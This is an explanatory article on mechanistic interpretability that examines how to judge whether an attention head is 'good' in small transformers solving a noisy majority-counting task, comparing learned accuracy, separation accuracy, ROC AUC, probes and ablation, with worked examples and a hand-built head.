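# When is an attention head a good head? Criteria for judging heads in small transformers

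## What does an attention head do, and in what senses can it be good?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and scores every possible next token. An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information from one token's position to another's. A toy transformer may have a single head, and a large language model can have more than a thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, often single out a few heads as important for some behaviour, but they do so for different reasons.

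Fraknói (2024) asked "When can we call a head 'good'?" in *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers*, a master's thesis at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest about very small transformers that learn to decide which of two digits is more frequent in a string. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of model and asked whether its heads each solve the whole problem in parallel or each solve a part of it. These models are so small that one can write down everything a head does, which makes them convenient for giving "good" a definite meaning.

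### The noisy majority task

Fraknói called the problem the noisy majority task, and the 2025 paper calls its version Count01. The input is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s in any order, followed by "=". The model must decide whether the string has more 1s than 0s. The 2s are noise and should make no difference. The right answer is "4" if there are more 1s than 0s and "5" otherwise, so a tie counts as "5". (The thesis has the two labels the other way round, and the paper itself uses one convention in its definition and the opposite one in a later passage.) After the answer, the model must produce a token that ends the string. Take this input:

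0 1 2 1 =

It has two 1s and one 0, so the model should write "4" and then the end token. Every string begins with a start token, which brings the vocabulary to eight tokens. Zsámboki and colleagues call the choice between "4" and "5" the semantic part of the task and the end token the syntactic part. Here, "good" means good at the semantic part unless otherwise noted. A model that has learned only that "4" or "5" must follow "=" has to guess between them, and gets about 50% of the answers right.

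Zsámboki and colleagues generated 10,000 strings. For each string, they drew the counts of 0s, 1s and 2s separately, then shuffled the digits.

| Set | Strings | 0s and 1s (range for each) | 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Validation | 1,500 | 101 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| Test | 1,500 | 151 to 200 | 0 to 200 |

Training strings have at most 300 digits and test strings have at least 302, so every test string is longer than any the model saw in training. The test strings are also more balanced. A training string can be all 1s, but in a test string 1s always make up between 43% and 57% of the digits that count.

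### Inside one head

The counting model is a one-layer, attention-only transformer. It has one row of heads working in parallel, without the feed-forward block that follows each row in an ordinary transformer. Most of the 2025 experiments use 16 heads.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of $d$ numbers learned in training (32 in the 16-head model). We write $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$. Unlike many transformers, this one adds no information about position to the embeddings, so a "1" has the same embedding wherever it stands and the order of the digits has no effect on the answer.

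Each head $h$ has three learned matrices, $Q_h$, $K_h$ and $V_h$. With them it turns every embedding into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = e_i Q_h, \qquad k_j = e_j K_h, \qquad v_j = e_j V_h$$

In the 16-head model these vectors have only two numbers each. The query belongs to the position that receives information, and the key belongs to a position that may supply it. The head takes their dot product to get an attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in each vector and the division keeps the scores from growing too large. Zsámboki and colleagues leave out the division, which makes no real difference because the learned matrices can absorb a constant factor.

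A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern. A head "attends" to a token only in the sense that the token's weight is large. The sum in the denominator stops at position $i$ because the model must predict the next token using only the tokens up to that position. The thesis and the paper both use this kind of generative model, which produces a string from left to right.

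The head output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern:

$$O_{h,i} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the receiving position is "=", and $\exp(s)$ is 9 for every 0 and every 1 but only 1 for the start token, the 2 and the "=" itself. These add up to 30 for the string above, so the 0 and the two 1s each get a weight of 0.3, and the other three tokens get about 0.03 each. Suppose also that each value vector is a single number, which is −1 for a 0, +1 for a 1, and 0 for everything else. The head output is then −0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3. If the last digit were a 0 instead of a 1, the output would be −0.3, so the sign of the output shows whether 0s or 1s are in the majority.

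Because the output is an average, it reflects proportions rather than totals. One extra 1 changes it a lot in a string of three counted digits but very little in a string of 350, which is part of why the test strings are hard.

### From head outputs to an answer

The output layer converts the head outputs into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Such a score is a logit. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's answer. At the "=" position, the logit of token $t$ is

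$$z_t = \sum_{h} O_h \cdot w_{h,t} + b_t$$

Here $O_h$ is the output of head $h$ at "=", $w_{h,t}$ is a vector of learned output weights, and $b_t$ is a bias, a constant the model learned for token $t$. The term $O_h \cdot w_{h,t}$ is the logit contribution of head $h$ to token $t$.

This formula is slightly simpler than the usual one. In a standard transformer, another matrix acts on the head outputs first, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the current token. Zsámboki and colleagues merged that matrix into the output weights and dropped the embedding, whose effect they found negligible. At "=" the embedding is the same in every string, so it could only add a constant. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in any transformer layer, not just in the counting model, work independently and that the model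 sums their outputs.

For the counting task only the difference between two logits matters:

$$z_4 - z_5 = \sum_h O_h \cdot (w_{h,4} - w_{h,5}) + (b_4 - b_5)$$

The model answers "4" when this is positive and "5" when it is negative. (The paper prints the formula with the two weight vectors swapped and without the biases.) Suppose the invented head has an output weight of +2 for "4" and −2 for "5". On the string `0 1 2 1 =`, it adds 0.6 to the logit of "4" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit of "5". A model with only this head and a very small bias towards "5" to break ties would solve the task.

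Put the formula for the head output into the logit contribution and the head comes apart into two pieces:

$$O_h \cdot w_{h,t} = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot w_{h,t})$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ depend only on queries and keys, and the terms in brackets depend only on values and output weights. Elhage and colleagues named these two pieces the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines how attending to a given token changes the logits. In a one-layer model without positions, each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have some 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. In the counting model, each has 64, most of which don't affect the answer. Only five kinds of token can come before the answer,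 so five attention scores and ten effects on the logits (five on "4" and five on "5") determine what a head contributes on a string of any length.

The QK table also fixes the ratio between the weight on a 0 and the weight on a 1, because the softmax denominator cancels, even though the weights themselves change from string to string with that denominator. Zsámboki and colleagues use such ratios to describe a head with a couple of numbers. None of this fully holds in deeper models, where the queries, keys and values of a later head depend on what earlier heads have added.

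### Five senses of "good"

The invented head is good by any standard, but only because every part of it fits. If we change one part at a time, the head is still good by some standards but not by others.

A head can be good in the sense that its output contains the answer, because a simple rule applied to that output alone can distinguish the strings with more 1s from the rest. For the invented head, the rule is to check whether the output is above zero. Information that can be recovered this way is usually called "decodable", and the counting work measures decodability using separation accuracy.

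Saying that the trained model uses the output is a further claim. It means that the learned output weights turn the information into logit contributions that favour the right answer. Suppose the invented head had a weight of +2 for both "4" and "5". Its output would still separate the strings perfectly, but it would raise both logits equally and so have no influence on the choice. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, distinguish between what information is present and what information is used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, draw the same distinction for small models that learn to close brackets in the right order. Learned accuracy, the second measure in the counting work, is an attempt to measure use.

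We can also judge a head by its attention pattern alone and call it good when it attends to the tokens that matter for the answer. This requires knowing beforehand which tokens those are. In the noisy majority task, they are the 0s and 1s. In the bracket task of Sharma and colleagues, each closing bracket has exactly one such token, the most recent opening bracket that has not yet been closed. This standard covers only the QK circuit, not the OV circuit. If the invented head had the value +1 for both 0 and 1, its attention pattern would be just as good, but its output would be 0.9 for both 0 1 2 1 = and 0 1 2 0 =.

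A head can also be good in the sense that the model does worse without it. The standard test is ablation, which replaces the head's output with zero or some other uninformative value. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) calls this property necessity and pairs it with sufficiency, which is tested by copying the outputs of a set of heads into a run on a different input and checking whether the decision carries over. A model can use a head that isn't necessary. If it has two identical copies of the invented head, it uses both, but it could lose either one because the other gets the sign right by itself. Conversely, a head can be necessary even though its output carries no information about the digits. Suppose a model's biases favour "4" by ten points, and a head adds ten points to "5" on every string. Without that head, the model would answer "4" every time. *Interpreting Transformers Through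 Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that when a head serves several functions, ablation can show that it is important without showing what it is important for.

Finally, a head may count as good only if it does the same job on other inputs, so that a description of it that fits one set of strings also fits strings of another length or make-up. If the invented head had a value of +1 for a 2 instead of 0, it would still get every majority right on strings with a single 2 and err only on ties, because each 2 would carry a ninth of the weight of a counted digit. On a string with 200 2s, the same head would answer "4" even where the 0s lead by as many as 22. Inputs vary in many more ways in models of ordinary language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore assigns roles to heads from their attention on the inputs under study instead of reusing labels from earlier work, on the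 ground that a head's role depends on the distribution of inputs.

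## Does the head's output contain the answer, and does the model use it?

Zsámboki and colleagues use three measures to answer these two questions for the counting model. Each measure applies to any group of heads, from a single head to all 16. Here, all three concern only the choice between "4" and "5" at the "=" position.

### Three ways to score a head

Learned accuracy keeps the trained model as it is and sets the output of every head outside the group to zero. For a group $H$, the logit of token $t$ becomes

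$$z_{t,H} = \sum_{h \in H} O_h \cdot w_{h,t} + b_t$$

The learned accuracy is the share of test strings that the model gets right with these logits. The biases $b_t$ stay at the values the model learned with all 16 heads in place.

Separation accuracy throws away the learned output weights and fits new ones. One runs the model on the 7,000 training strings, records the outputs of the chosen heads at "=", and joins them into one list of numbers $r_i$ for each string. A linear support vector machine then looks for the flat boundary that best divides the two classes. It minimises

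$$\|w\|^2 + C\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(r_i \cdot w + b)\bigr)^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The term for a string is zero if the string lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and it grows as the string moves towards the wrong side. (Both the thesis and the paper say that they use this "squared hinge loss", but they print the formula without the square.) The first part of the expression penalises large weights, and $C$ determines how little that penalty counts. Both works set $C$ to 1,000, a weak penalty, so that the classifier can separate classes that lie close together. The separation accuracy is the share of the 1,500 test strings that fall on the correct side. For a single head, whose output has two numbers, the boundary is just a straight line in a plane.

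The third measure, ROC AUC, keeps the learned output weights. It treats the group's contribution to the logit of "4" as a score for each string. ROC AUC is the probability that a random string whose answer is "4" scores higher than a random string whose answer is "5". It is 0.5 if the score is unrelated to the answer and 1 if every "4" string scores higher than every "5" string. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Zsámboki and colleagues do the same for the logit of "5", with the classes swapped, and report the larger value.

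Because ROC AUC is computed from one logit at a time, a high value doesn't guarantee that the head helps. The invented head with an output weight of +2 for both "4" and "5" would have an ROC AUC of 1, even though it doesn't affect the choice between them. If its weight for "5" were +4, its ROC AUC would still be 1, but it would push the decision the wrong way on every string. Ranking the strings by the difference $z_4 - z_5$ would reveal both problems, but the paper's definition doesn't use this difference.

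### The scores of the 16 heads

With 16 heads and an embedding size of 32, the whole model almost always reaches near-perfect test accuracy. About half of its heads succeed, with a separation accuracy above 98%. Around 40% fail, with a separation accuracy close to 50%, and the few others fall in between. The 98% threshold is strict because one string in 50 is a tie when the counts of 0s and 1s are both drawn from 151 to 200, so a head that gets every tie wrong and everything else right scores about 98%.

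The same heads look useless by learned accuracy, since all but one score 50%. Their ROC AUC values lie between the two extremes, and most heads contribute meaningfully to at least one of the two logits.

Zsámboki and colleagues also computed the three measures for all 65,535 possible groups of heads. Groups of three or four heads separate the classes almost perfectly, and their ROC AUC is nearly as high. Learned accuracy rises much more slowly as groups get larger. High learned accuracy requires most of the heads, and Zsámboki and colleagues report that a perfect score requires all 16. In other training runs, however, a few pairs do far better than the typical pair.

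The learned accuracies in the paper's appendix, which covers three training runs, probably come from only 16 test strings per head, since the plots are labeled "16 lines" and every value is a multiple of one sixteenth. That is too few to judge a head of middling quality, but it makes the scores of exactly 50% more informative. Of the 48 single heads in these runs, 47 score exactly 0.50 and one scores 0.56. A head that guessed at random would get exactly 8 out of 16 strings right only about one time in five, while a head that always gives the same answer would do so every time, as long as the sample has eight strings of each class. So the single heads are probably giving one fixed answer regardless of the input, rather than guessing.

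Fraknói found less uniform results in three runs with models of the same size. In one run, a single head has a learned accuracy of 100%, four others score between 85% and 92%, and ten are at 51%. The best single head reaches 79% in another run and only 52% in the remaining one. Adding a head can also lower accuracy, which fell from 100% to 58% when head 0 was added to the perfect head. Fraknói concluded that the output layer probably focuses on a few heads and that the others may just help its decision. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results, where almost no head achieves anything alone, and neither work explains the difference. The thesis reports separation accuracies for three other runs, so one can't check whether the heads that did well alone also had the most separable outputs.

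### How a head with the answer can score 50%

Two heads are enough to produce the gap between the measures. Let $s$ be +1 on strings whose answer is "4" and −1 on strings whose answer is "5". Suppose the two classes are equally common and the output biases are zero. Head A contributes $-2 + s$ to the difference $z_4 - z_5$, and head B contributes $+2 + s$.

| Heads left in the model | $z_4 - z_5$ if the answer is "4" | $z_4 - z_5$ if the answer is "5" | The model's answer | Learned accuracy |
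|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | always "5" | 50% |
| B | +3 | +1 | always "4" | 50% |
| A and B | +2 | −2 | always right | 100% |

A fitted classifier separates the strings perfectly using either head's output, with the boundary at −2 for head A and +2 for head B. ROC AUC is also perfect if each head raises one logit by as much as it lowers the other, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of the strings.

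The model does use head A, which supplies half of the signal behind every answer. On its own, head A lacks only the constant +2 from head B. Setting head B to zero removes that constant along with head B's half of the signal. Replacing head B's output with its average instead would make the difference $-2 + s + 2 = s$, and head A would score 100%.

The invented head with equal output weights for "4" and "5", which the model really doesn't use, also has a learned accuracy of 50% on its own. Learned accuracy therefore can't distinguish it from head A, which does half of the task.

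In the counting model, it takes only a small constant to drown out the signal, because the test strings are so balanced. Consider a head that attends equally to 0s and 1s and ignores everything else. Let $c_0$ be what the head would add to $z_4 - z_5$ if all its attention were on 0s, and $c_1$ the same for 1s. On a string with $n_0$ 0s and $n_1$ 1s, it contributes

$$\frac{n_0 c_0 + n_1 c_1}{n_0 + n_1} = \frac{c_0 + c_1}{2} + \frac{c_1 - c_0}{2} \cdot \frac{n_1 - n_0}{n_0 + n_1}$$

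The first term on the right is the same for every string, and only the second depends on the answer. In the test set, the last fraction always lies between −0.14 and +0.14, and its average size is about 0.05. Suppose $c_0$ is −1 and $c_1$ is +1.4. The first term is then 0.2, while the second is at most 1.2 × 0.14, or about 0.17, in size. Unless the output biases compensate, this head answers "4" on every test string, even though its output separates the classes perfectly. To do well alone, a head needs values of $c_0$ and $c_1$ that almost exactly cancel, or output biases that offset the first term. Probably few heads meet this condition by chance.

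### Does the end token explain the biases?

Zsámboki and colleagues found that many heads are strongly biased towards "4" or towards "5", and they attribute this to the syntactic part of the task. The same output weights have to work at two positions. At "=", the right answer must have a higher logit than the end token, and at the next position the end token must have the highest logit. On their account, the biases balance these two demands.

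One piece of evidence is a plot of each head's logit contributions at both positions. Within a single head, the order of the logits for "4", "5" and the end token stays about the same, but the balance shifts towards the end token once the answer has appeared. The other is a test of how difficult the end token is to predict. Across five training runs with 80 heads in total, a single head had a 0.46 probability of achieving 100% learned accuracy on the end token, or about 37 heads. For pairs of heads, the probability was 0.5.

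This shows that the heads are biased and that the syntactic part is easy, but it doesn't show that the syntactic part causes the biases. The figure of 0.46 seems to cover only the position after the answer. If so, a head that favours the end token everywhere would also get a perfect score, even though it would interfere at "=". Predicting the end token also doesn't require one head to prefer "4" and another to prefer "5", since the end token has to beat both. Fraknói worked out by hand the weights of a model that does both parts of the task with a single head and one-number embeddings.

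A simpler explanation is that the constants may be left over from the random starting weights, which would give nearly every head some constant. Training adjusts the model according to its total logits, so if the constants of the 16 heads cancel out in the sum, there is little pressure to remove any one of them. Zsámboki and colleagues observe that the sizes of the heads' output weights barely change during training. They attribute this to the end token, but it fits leftover constants just as well.

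The thesis runs suggest that some of the constant may come from outside the heads. Because of the ties, one answer is right on about 49% of the test strings and the other on about 51%. In Fraknói's plots, 39 of the 48 single heads score 51% and none scores 49%. If some heads always gave one answer and the rest always gave the other, like A and B, the scores would be split between the two values. Most of the heads therefore seem to lean the same way when left alone, as one would expect if the output biases, which training tuned for 16 heads, overwhelm whichever head remains.

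The direct test would be to train the same model without the end token and see whether the biases shrink. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports such a run, so the end token remains only a possible cause of the biases. Whatever their cause, the biases would produce the low learned accuracies.

### What a fitted classifier can establish

A probe is a classifier fit to a network's internal activity, and separation accuracy is its test accuracy. A standard objection to probes is that they show what information is available but not whether the network uses it. People often confuse this with a separate worry, that the probe may have learned the task by itself, so its accuracy may depend little on the network.

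Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising labels. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, a language model that predates most of today's transformers. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is assigned a part of speech at random, so a probe can only memorise the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

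| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words, so its result is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Later work disputed how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task is too unlike language, because in it a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of attaching a classifier, reached 74.5% on a control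 task. That score would make it the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Memorisation is hardly a concern for a single head in the counting model, because the classifier has only two weights and one constant to fit 7,000 strings. If we gave the strings random labels, the classifier would do little better than chance.

A comparison with untrained heads raises a stronger objection. Zsámboki and colleagues measured the separation accuracy of 10,000 heads with random weights and found that many did reasonably well, although only 1.3% separated the classes perfectly. Any head that averages over the digits with suitable weights will produce an output that reflects their proportions, even without training. Training makes heads either very good or very bad at separating the classes. But if a head's output can contain the answer before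 training, finding the answer there is weak evidence that the trained model uses the head.

The point about use comes mainly from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs for one group of models. Tense could not help these models with their task, but a probe could recover the tense of new sentences from them about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. For one architecture, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to 60–63%, still above chance.

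In the counting model, by contrast, the probe tests for the same answer that training rewards. The complete model gets that answer right, so it must be using the information from somewhere, but separation accuracy doesn't show which heads it comes from. If eight heads all contain the answer, the model could use all eight or only three, and the eight scores would be the same either way.

Testing whether the model uses the information in a head's output requires altering that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this kind of test by removing a property that a probe has found in a language model's internal activity. It reports that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property for its predictions.

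Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) ran a similar check on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters. They started from a probe for whether a statement is true and split the model's activity into thousands of components, called features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was narrower when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). So even a probe that picks up something the model uses can put much of its weight on features that matter less to the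 model's answer.

The weak penalty in separation accuracy could add to this problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a class. For each independent direction in which the network's activity varies, such a probe learns the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the activity in that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activity, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which almost nothing happens can get an enormous weight, because the formula divides by a variance close to zero. In a small transformer trained on a simple random process, the unpenalised probe had an error about 40 times smaller than that of the penalised probe they compared it with. But when they shifted the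 network's activity along the directions it had found, the output barely moved. The penalised probe, whose penalty they had chosen for the effect of such shifts, changed the output mostly as intended.

A single counting head's output has only two directions, which leaves a classifier little room to rely on differences the model doesn't use. All 16 heads together have 32 directions, and a weakly penalised classifier could rely on faint differences among them that the model's output layer does not use. The near-perfect separation accuracy of larger groups is therefore less informative about the model than the scores of single heads. This remains a suspicion, because the analysis by Emneby and colleagues does not cover classifiers such as support vector machines. Fraknói warns that the choice of separation algorithm strongly affects the results, and repeating the measurement with a smaller $C$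 would be an easy way to test the suspicion.

### Single-head performance in vision transformers

Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025), in *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, developed a measure that combines fitting a new classifier with silencing heads. Their models sort small photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, into 100 classes. The main model has seven layers with four heads each and classifies about 81% of the images correctly.

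To score the heads of a layer, they cut the trained network off right after that layer's attention heads and freeze everything before the cut. They then train a new classifier on the outputs of all the layer's heads together. Next, they silence the classifier's inputs from every head but one and run the validation images through the network. This produces a 100-by-100 table, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average score that class $j$ receives on images whose true class is $i$. They divide the table by its largest entry and keep only the entries above a threshold, usually 0.3. A surviving diagonal entry means that the head recognises that class, while most surviving off-diagonal entries count as noise.

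In the last layer, each head recognises about 37 of the 100 classes, with only 12 or 13 noise entries among the 10,000 in its table. Typically, one or two of the four heads recognise a given class. Heads in the first layer recognise about as many classes but have about 235 noise entries. When Gross and colleagues trained models with 32 smaller heads in the last layer, each head recognised about 15 classes and produced much more noise, but about five heads recognised each class. The whole model's accuracy stayed at 81%.

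Separation accuracy gives each head its own classifier, but this measure uses a single classifier trained on all the heads of the layer, so the weight given to one head depends on what the others provide. The classifier is also separate from the trained model's own output layer, so the table can't show how later layers use the head, an objection that applies to any probe. Since the entries are averages, they also don't show how often the head would pick the right class for an individual image.

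Biases can distort this measure too, though in another way, because a difference in constants alone can make two heads that carry exactly the same information look like detectors of different answers. Suppose the new classifier weighted heads A and B exactly as in the two-head example, with each contribution split evenly between the two logits. With head B silenced, the average score for "5" is 1.5 on strings whose answer is "5" and 0.5 on the others, while the scores for "4" are always negative. Dividing by the largest entry turns 1.5 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.33. At a threshold of 0.6, which Gross and colleagues also try, head A looks like a clean detector of "5", and by the same arithmetic head B looks like a clean detector of "4". At 0.3, each head also has one noise entry.

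## What must a head do to count well?

Starting with a head whose numbers are all known is the easiest way to see why some heads in the counting model succeed and others fail.

### A head built by hand

In Fraknói's single-head solution, each embedding, query, key and value is one number. The three learned matrices all equal 1, so a token's query, key and value equal its embedding. The embeddings depend on one large constant $N$. The query at the "=" position is 1, so each token's attention score also equals its embedding.

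| Token | Embedding | With $N = 10$ | exp(score) at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| = | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | $N$ | 10 | 22,026 |
| 1 | $N + 1$ | 11 | 59,874 |

The 0s and 1s get almost all of the attention, and a 1 gets $e \approx 2.72$ times as much as a 0. For a string with three 0s and five 1s, the output is therefore

$$\frac{3 \cdot 10 + 5e \cdot 11}{3 + 5e} \approx 10.82$$

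The output rises with the share of 1s, from 10 for all 0s to 11 for all 1s. On a tie, it is $(10 + 11e)/(1 + e) \approx 10.73$ whatever the length of the string, and this value is the threshold. Since 10.82 is above it, the model correctly answers "4". The inequality in the paper's appendix is reversed, since it puts the output above the threshold when the 0s are in the majority.

These figures leave out the small weights on the other tokens, but we can calculate their effect exactly. Subtracting the threshold from the output and multiplying the difference by the softmax denominator, which is positive, gives a sum with the same sign as the difference. Each token contributes exp(score) × (value − threshold) to this sum. A 1 adds 16,103, a 0 subtracts the same amount, a 2 subtracts 10.73, and the start token and the "=" together subtract 37.2. The head therefore gives the right answer for a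 string of any length with at most 1,497 2s, and the test strings have at most 200. Above 1,497, it can fail when the string has just one more 1 than 0s.

The same head also handles the end token. The tokens "4" and "5" have the embedding $N^2$, or 100, and attend almost entirely to themselves. The head's output at these tokens is therefore about 100, far above any output at "=", and the output layer can use this difference to predict the end of the string.

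### The attention ratios of trained heads

Two ratios describe how a head divides its attention at "=":

$$w_{01} = \frac{\text{weight on one 0}}{\text{weight on one 1}}, \qquad w_{02} = \frac{\text{weight on one 0}}{\text{weight on one 2}}$$

Both are the same for every string. The hand-built head has a $w_{01}$ of $1/e$, or 0.37, and a $w_{02}$ of about 22,000.

Zsámboki and colleagues found that successful heads have a $w_{01}$ near 1 and a $w_{02}$ above 10. They attend about equally to 0s and 1s and mostly ignore the 2s. In the run for which the paper plots all 16 heads, the seven heads with a separation accuracy of at least 0.98 have a $w_{01}$ between 0.93 and 1.26. Their $w_{02}$ varies much more, from 16 to 1,476. Here are four heads from that run:

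| Head | Separation accuracy | $w_{01}$ | $w_{02}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 4,898 | 4,113 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 0.72 |

Head 0 counts well because its outputs lie along the line between the value vectors of 0 and 1, and their position on this line shows which digit is more frequent.

Heads 1 and 2 in the paper fail in two different ways. Head 1 attends almost only to 0s. When a string has equally many 0s and 1s, all the 1s together get about 0.02% of the weight that goes to these digits. The outputs therefore collapse into a single point, the value vector of 0, for all but 73 training strings, which contain no 0s.

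Head 2 gives a 2 about twice as much weight as a 0, so the number of 2s adds noise to the output. It also has the first fault, because it gives a 0 seventy times as much weight as a 1.

Judging by head 3, counting the 2s isn't so harmful by itself. The head gives a 2 more weight than a 0 and almost nine times as much as a 1, yet it only narrowly misses the 98% threshold for success.

### Setting the attention by hand

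These are only correlations, so Zsámboki and colleagues also changed the attention directly. In a trained model, they set the attention at "=" to zero for every token except the digits. They then chose the ratios themselves and measured separation accuracy again, without changing the value vectors.

When the attention to 2s was also set to zero, all the heads were nearly perfect for any $w_{01}$ between about 0.1 and 10. This included the heads that had failed before the intervention, so their value vectors were already usable. Outside this range, average accuracy fell sharply and the heads differed more from one another.

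When Zsámboki and colleagues set $w_{01}$ to 1 and varied $w_{02}$, accuracy rose as the 2s got less attention. They call this effect "huge", while Fraknói, who ran the same kind of test, thought the difference was not that large. Fraknói's description fits the plots better. Average accuracy stays above 0.9 in Fraknói's thesis even when a 2 gets ten times as much weight as a 0, and above 0.8 in the paper by Zsámboki and colleagues when a 2 gets a hundred times as much.

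Zsámboki and colleagues concluded that the attention pattern essentially determines how well a head performs and that the value vectors matter little. This is a fair description of heads that ignore the 2s. But if a head can attend mainly to 2s and still get most strings right, something other than its attention must be keeping the 2s from distorting the answer.

### Are these ratios necessary?

Fraknói remarks that successful heads happen to have these ratios but don't need them in theory. Neither the thesis nor the paper works out what a head does need, but we can do so with the method we used to check the hand-built head.

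Take any linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$. Multiplying its score $O \cdot w + b$ by the softmax denominator leaves the sign unchanged and gives

$$n_0 g_0 + n_1 g_1 + n_2 g_2 + c, \qquad g_t = \exp(s_t)\,(v_t \cdot w + b)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times digit $t$ occurs, $s_t$ is its attention score, $v_t$ is its value vector, and $c$ is the combined effect of the start token and the "=". For the answer to be right on strings of every length, this sum must be positive exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. That requires three things:

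- $g_1 = -g_0 > 0$, so that a 0 and a 1 cancel. Otherwise, the mismatch would add up and eventually overturn a narrow lead.
- $g_2 = 0$. Otherwise, enough 2s could overturn any lead.
- $-g_1 < c \le 0$, so that the two fixed tokens matter less than a single digit and ties still count as "5".

On strings of limited length, these conditions only have to hold approximately, though even a mismatch of about half a percent between $g_0$ and $g_1$ can cause errors on the test strings. Neither $w_{01}$ nor $w_{02}$ appears directly in the conditions.

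**If the head ignores the 2s.** The output then depends only on the ratio of 1s to 0s. As this ratio grows, the output moves along the straight line from $v_0$ to $v_1$. Every tie lands on the same point:

$$T = \frac{w_{01} v_0 + v_1}{w_{01} + 1}$$

A boundary through $T$ separates the two answers perfectly, so a threshold exists for any finite positive $w_{01}$, provided $v_0$ and $v_1$ differ. Fraknói makes a similar argument, but the formula in the thesis is right only when the two digits get equal weight.

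What $w_{01}$ does change is how far apart the outputs are. Near a tie, one extra 1 moves the output by about

$$\frac{w_{01}}{(1 + w_{01})^2} \cdot \frac{1}{n_0}$$

of the distance from $v_0$ to $v_1$. This is largest when $w_{01}$ is 1. The hand-built head loses about a fifth of this spacing. At a $w_{01}$ of 10 or 0.1, a third of it is left, at 100 about a twenty-fifth, and in head 1 less than a thousandth. This fits the wide range of ratios that worked in the intervention and the sharp drop outside it.

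It also means that the output of head 1 may contain the answer despite the head's low score, in differences too small for the classifier to use. With all its weights at zero, the classifier's objective, as both works define it, would equal $C$, or 1,000. The fitted weights therefore have a combined length of at most $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Across the test set, the changing ratio of 1s to 0s moves the output of head 1 by only about 0.01% of the distance between $v_0$ and $v_1$. Even the largest allowed weights would turn this into a difference of a few hundredths, while the classifier is penalised for any string less than a full unit from the boundary. The few training strings without 0s lie far from the others and probably have an outsized influence on the boundary's position.

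**If the head attends to the 2s**, then $g_2$ can be zero only when the value vector of 2 lies exactly on the boundary. In a head with one dimension, this means that $v_2$ must equal the threshold $T$. For example, suppose a head attends equally to every token, so that $w_{01}$ and $w_{02}$ are both 1, and a 0 has the value −1, a 1 has the value +1, and everything else has the value 0. The output is then $n_1 - n_0$ divided by the number of tokens, which always has the right sign, and adding 2s moves it closer to zero without changing its sign.

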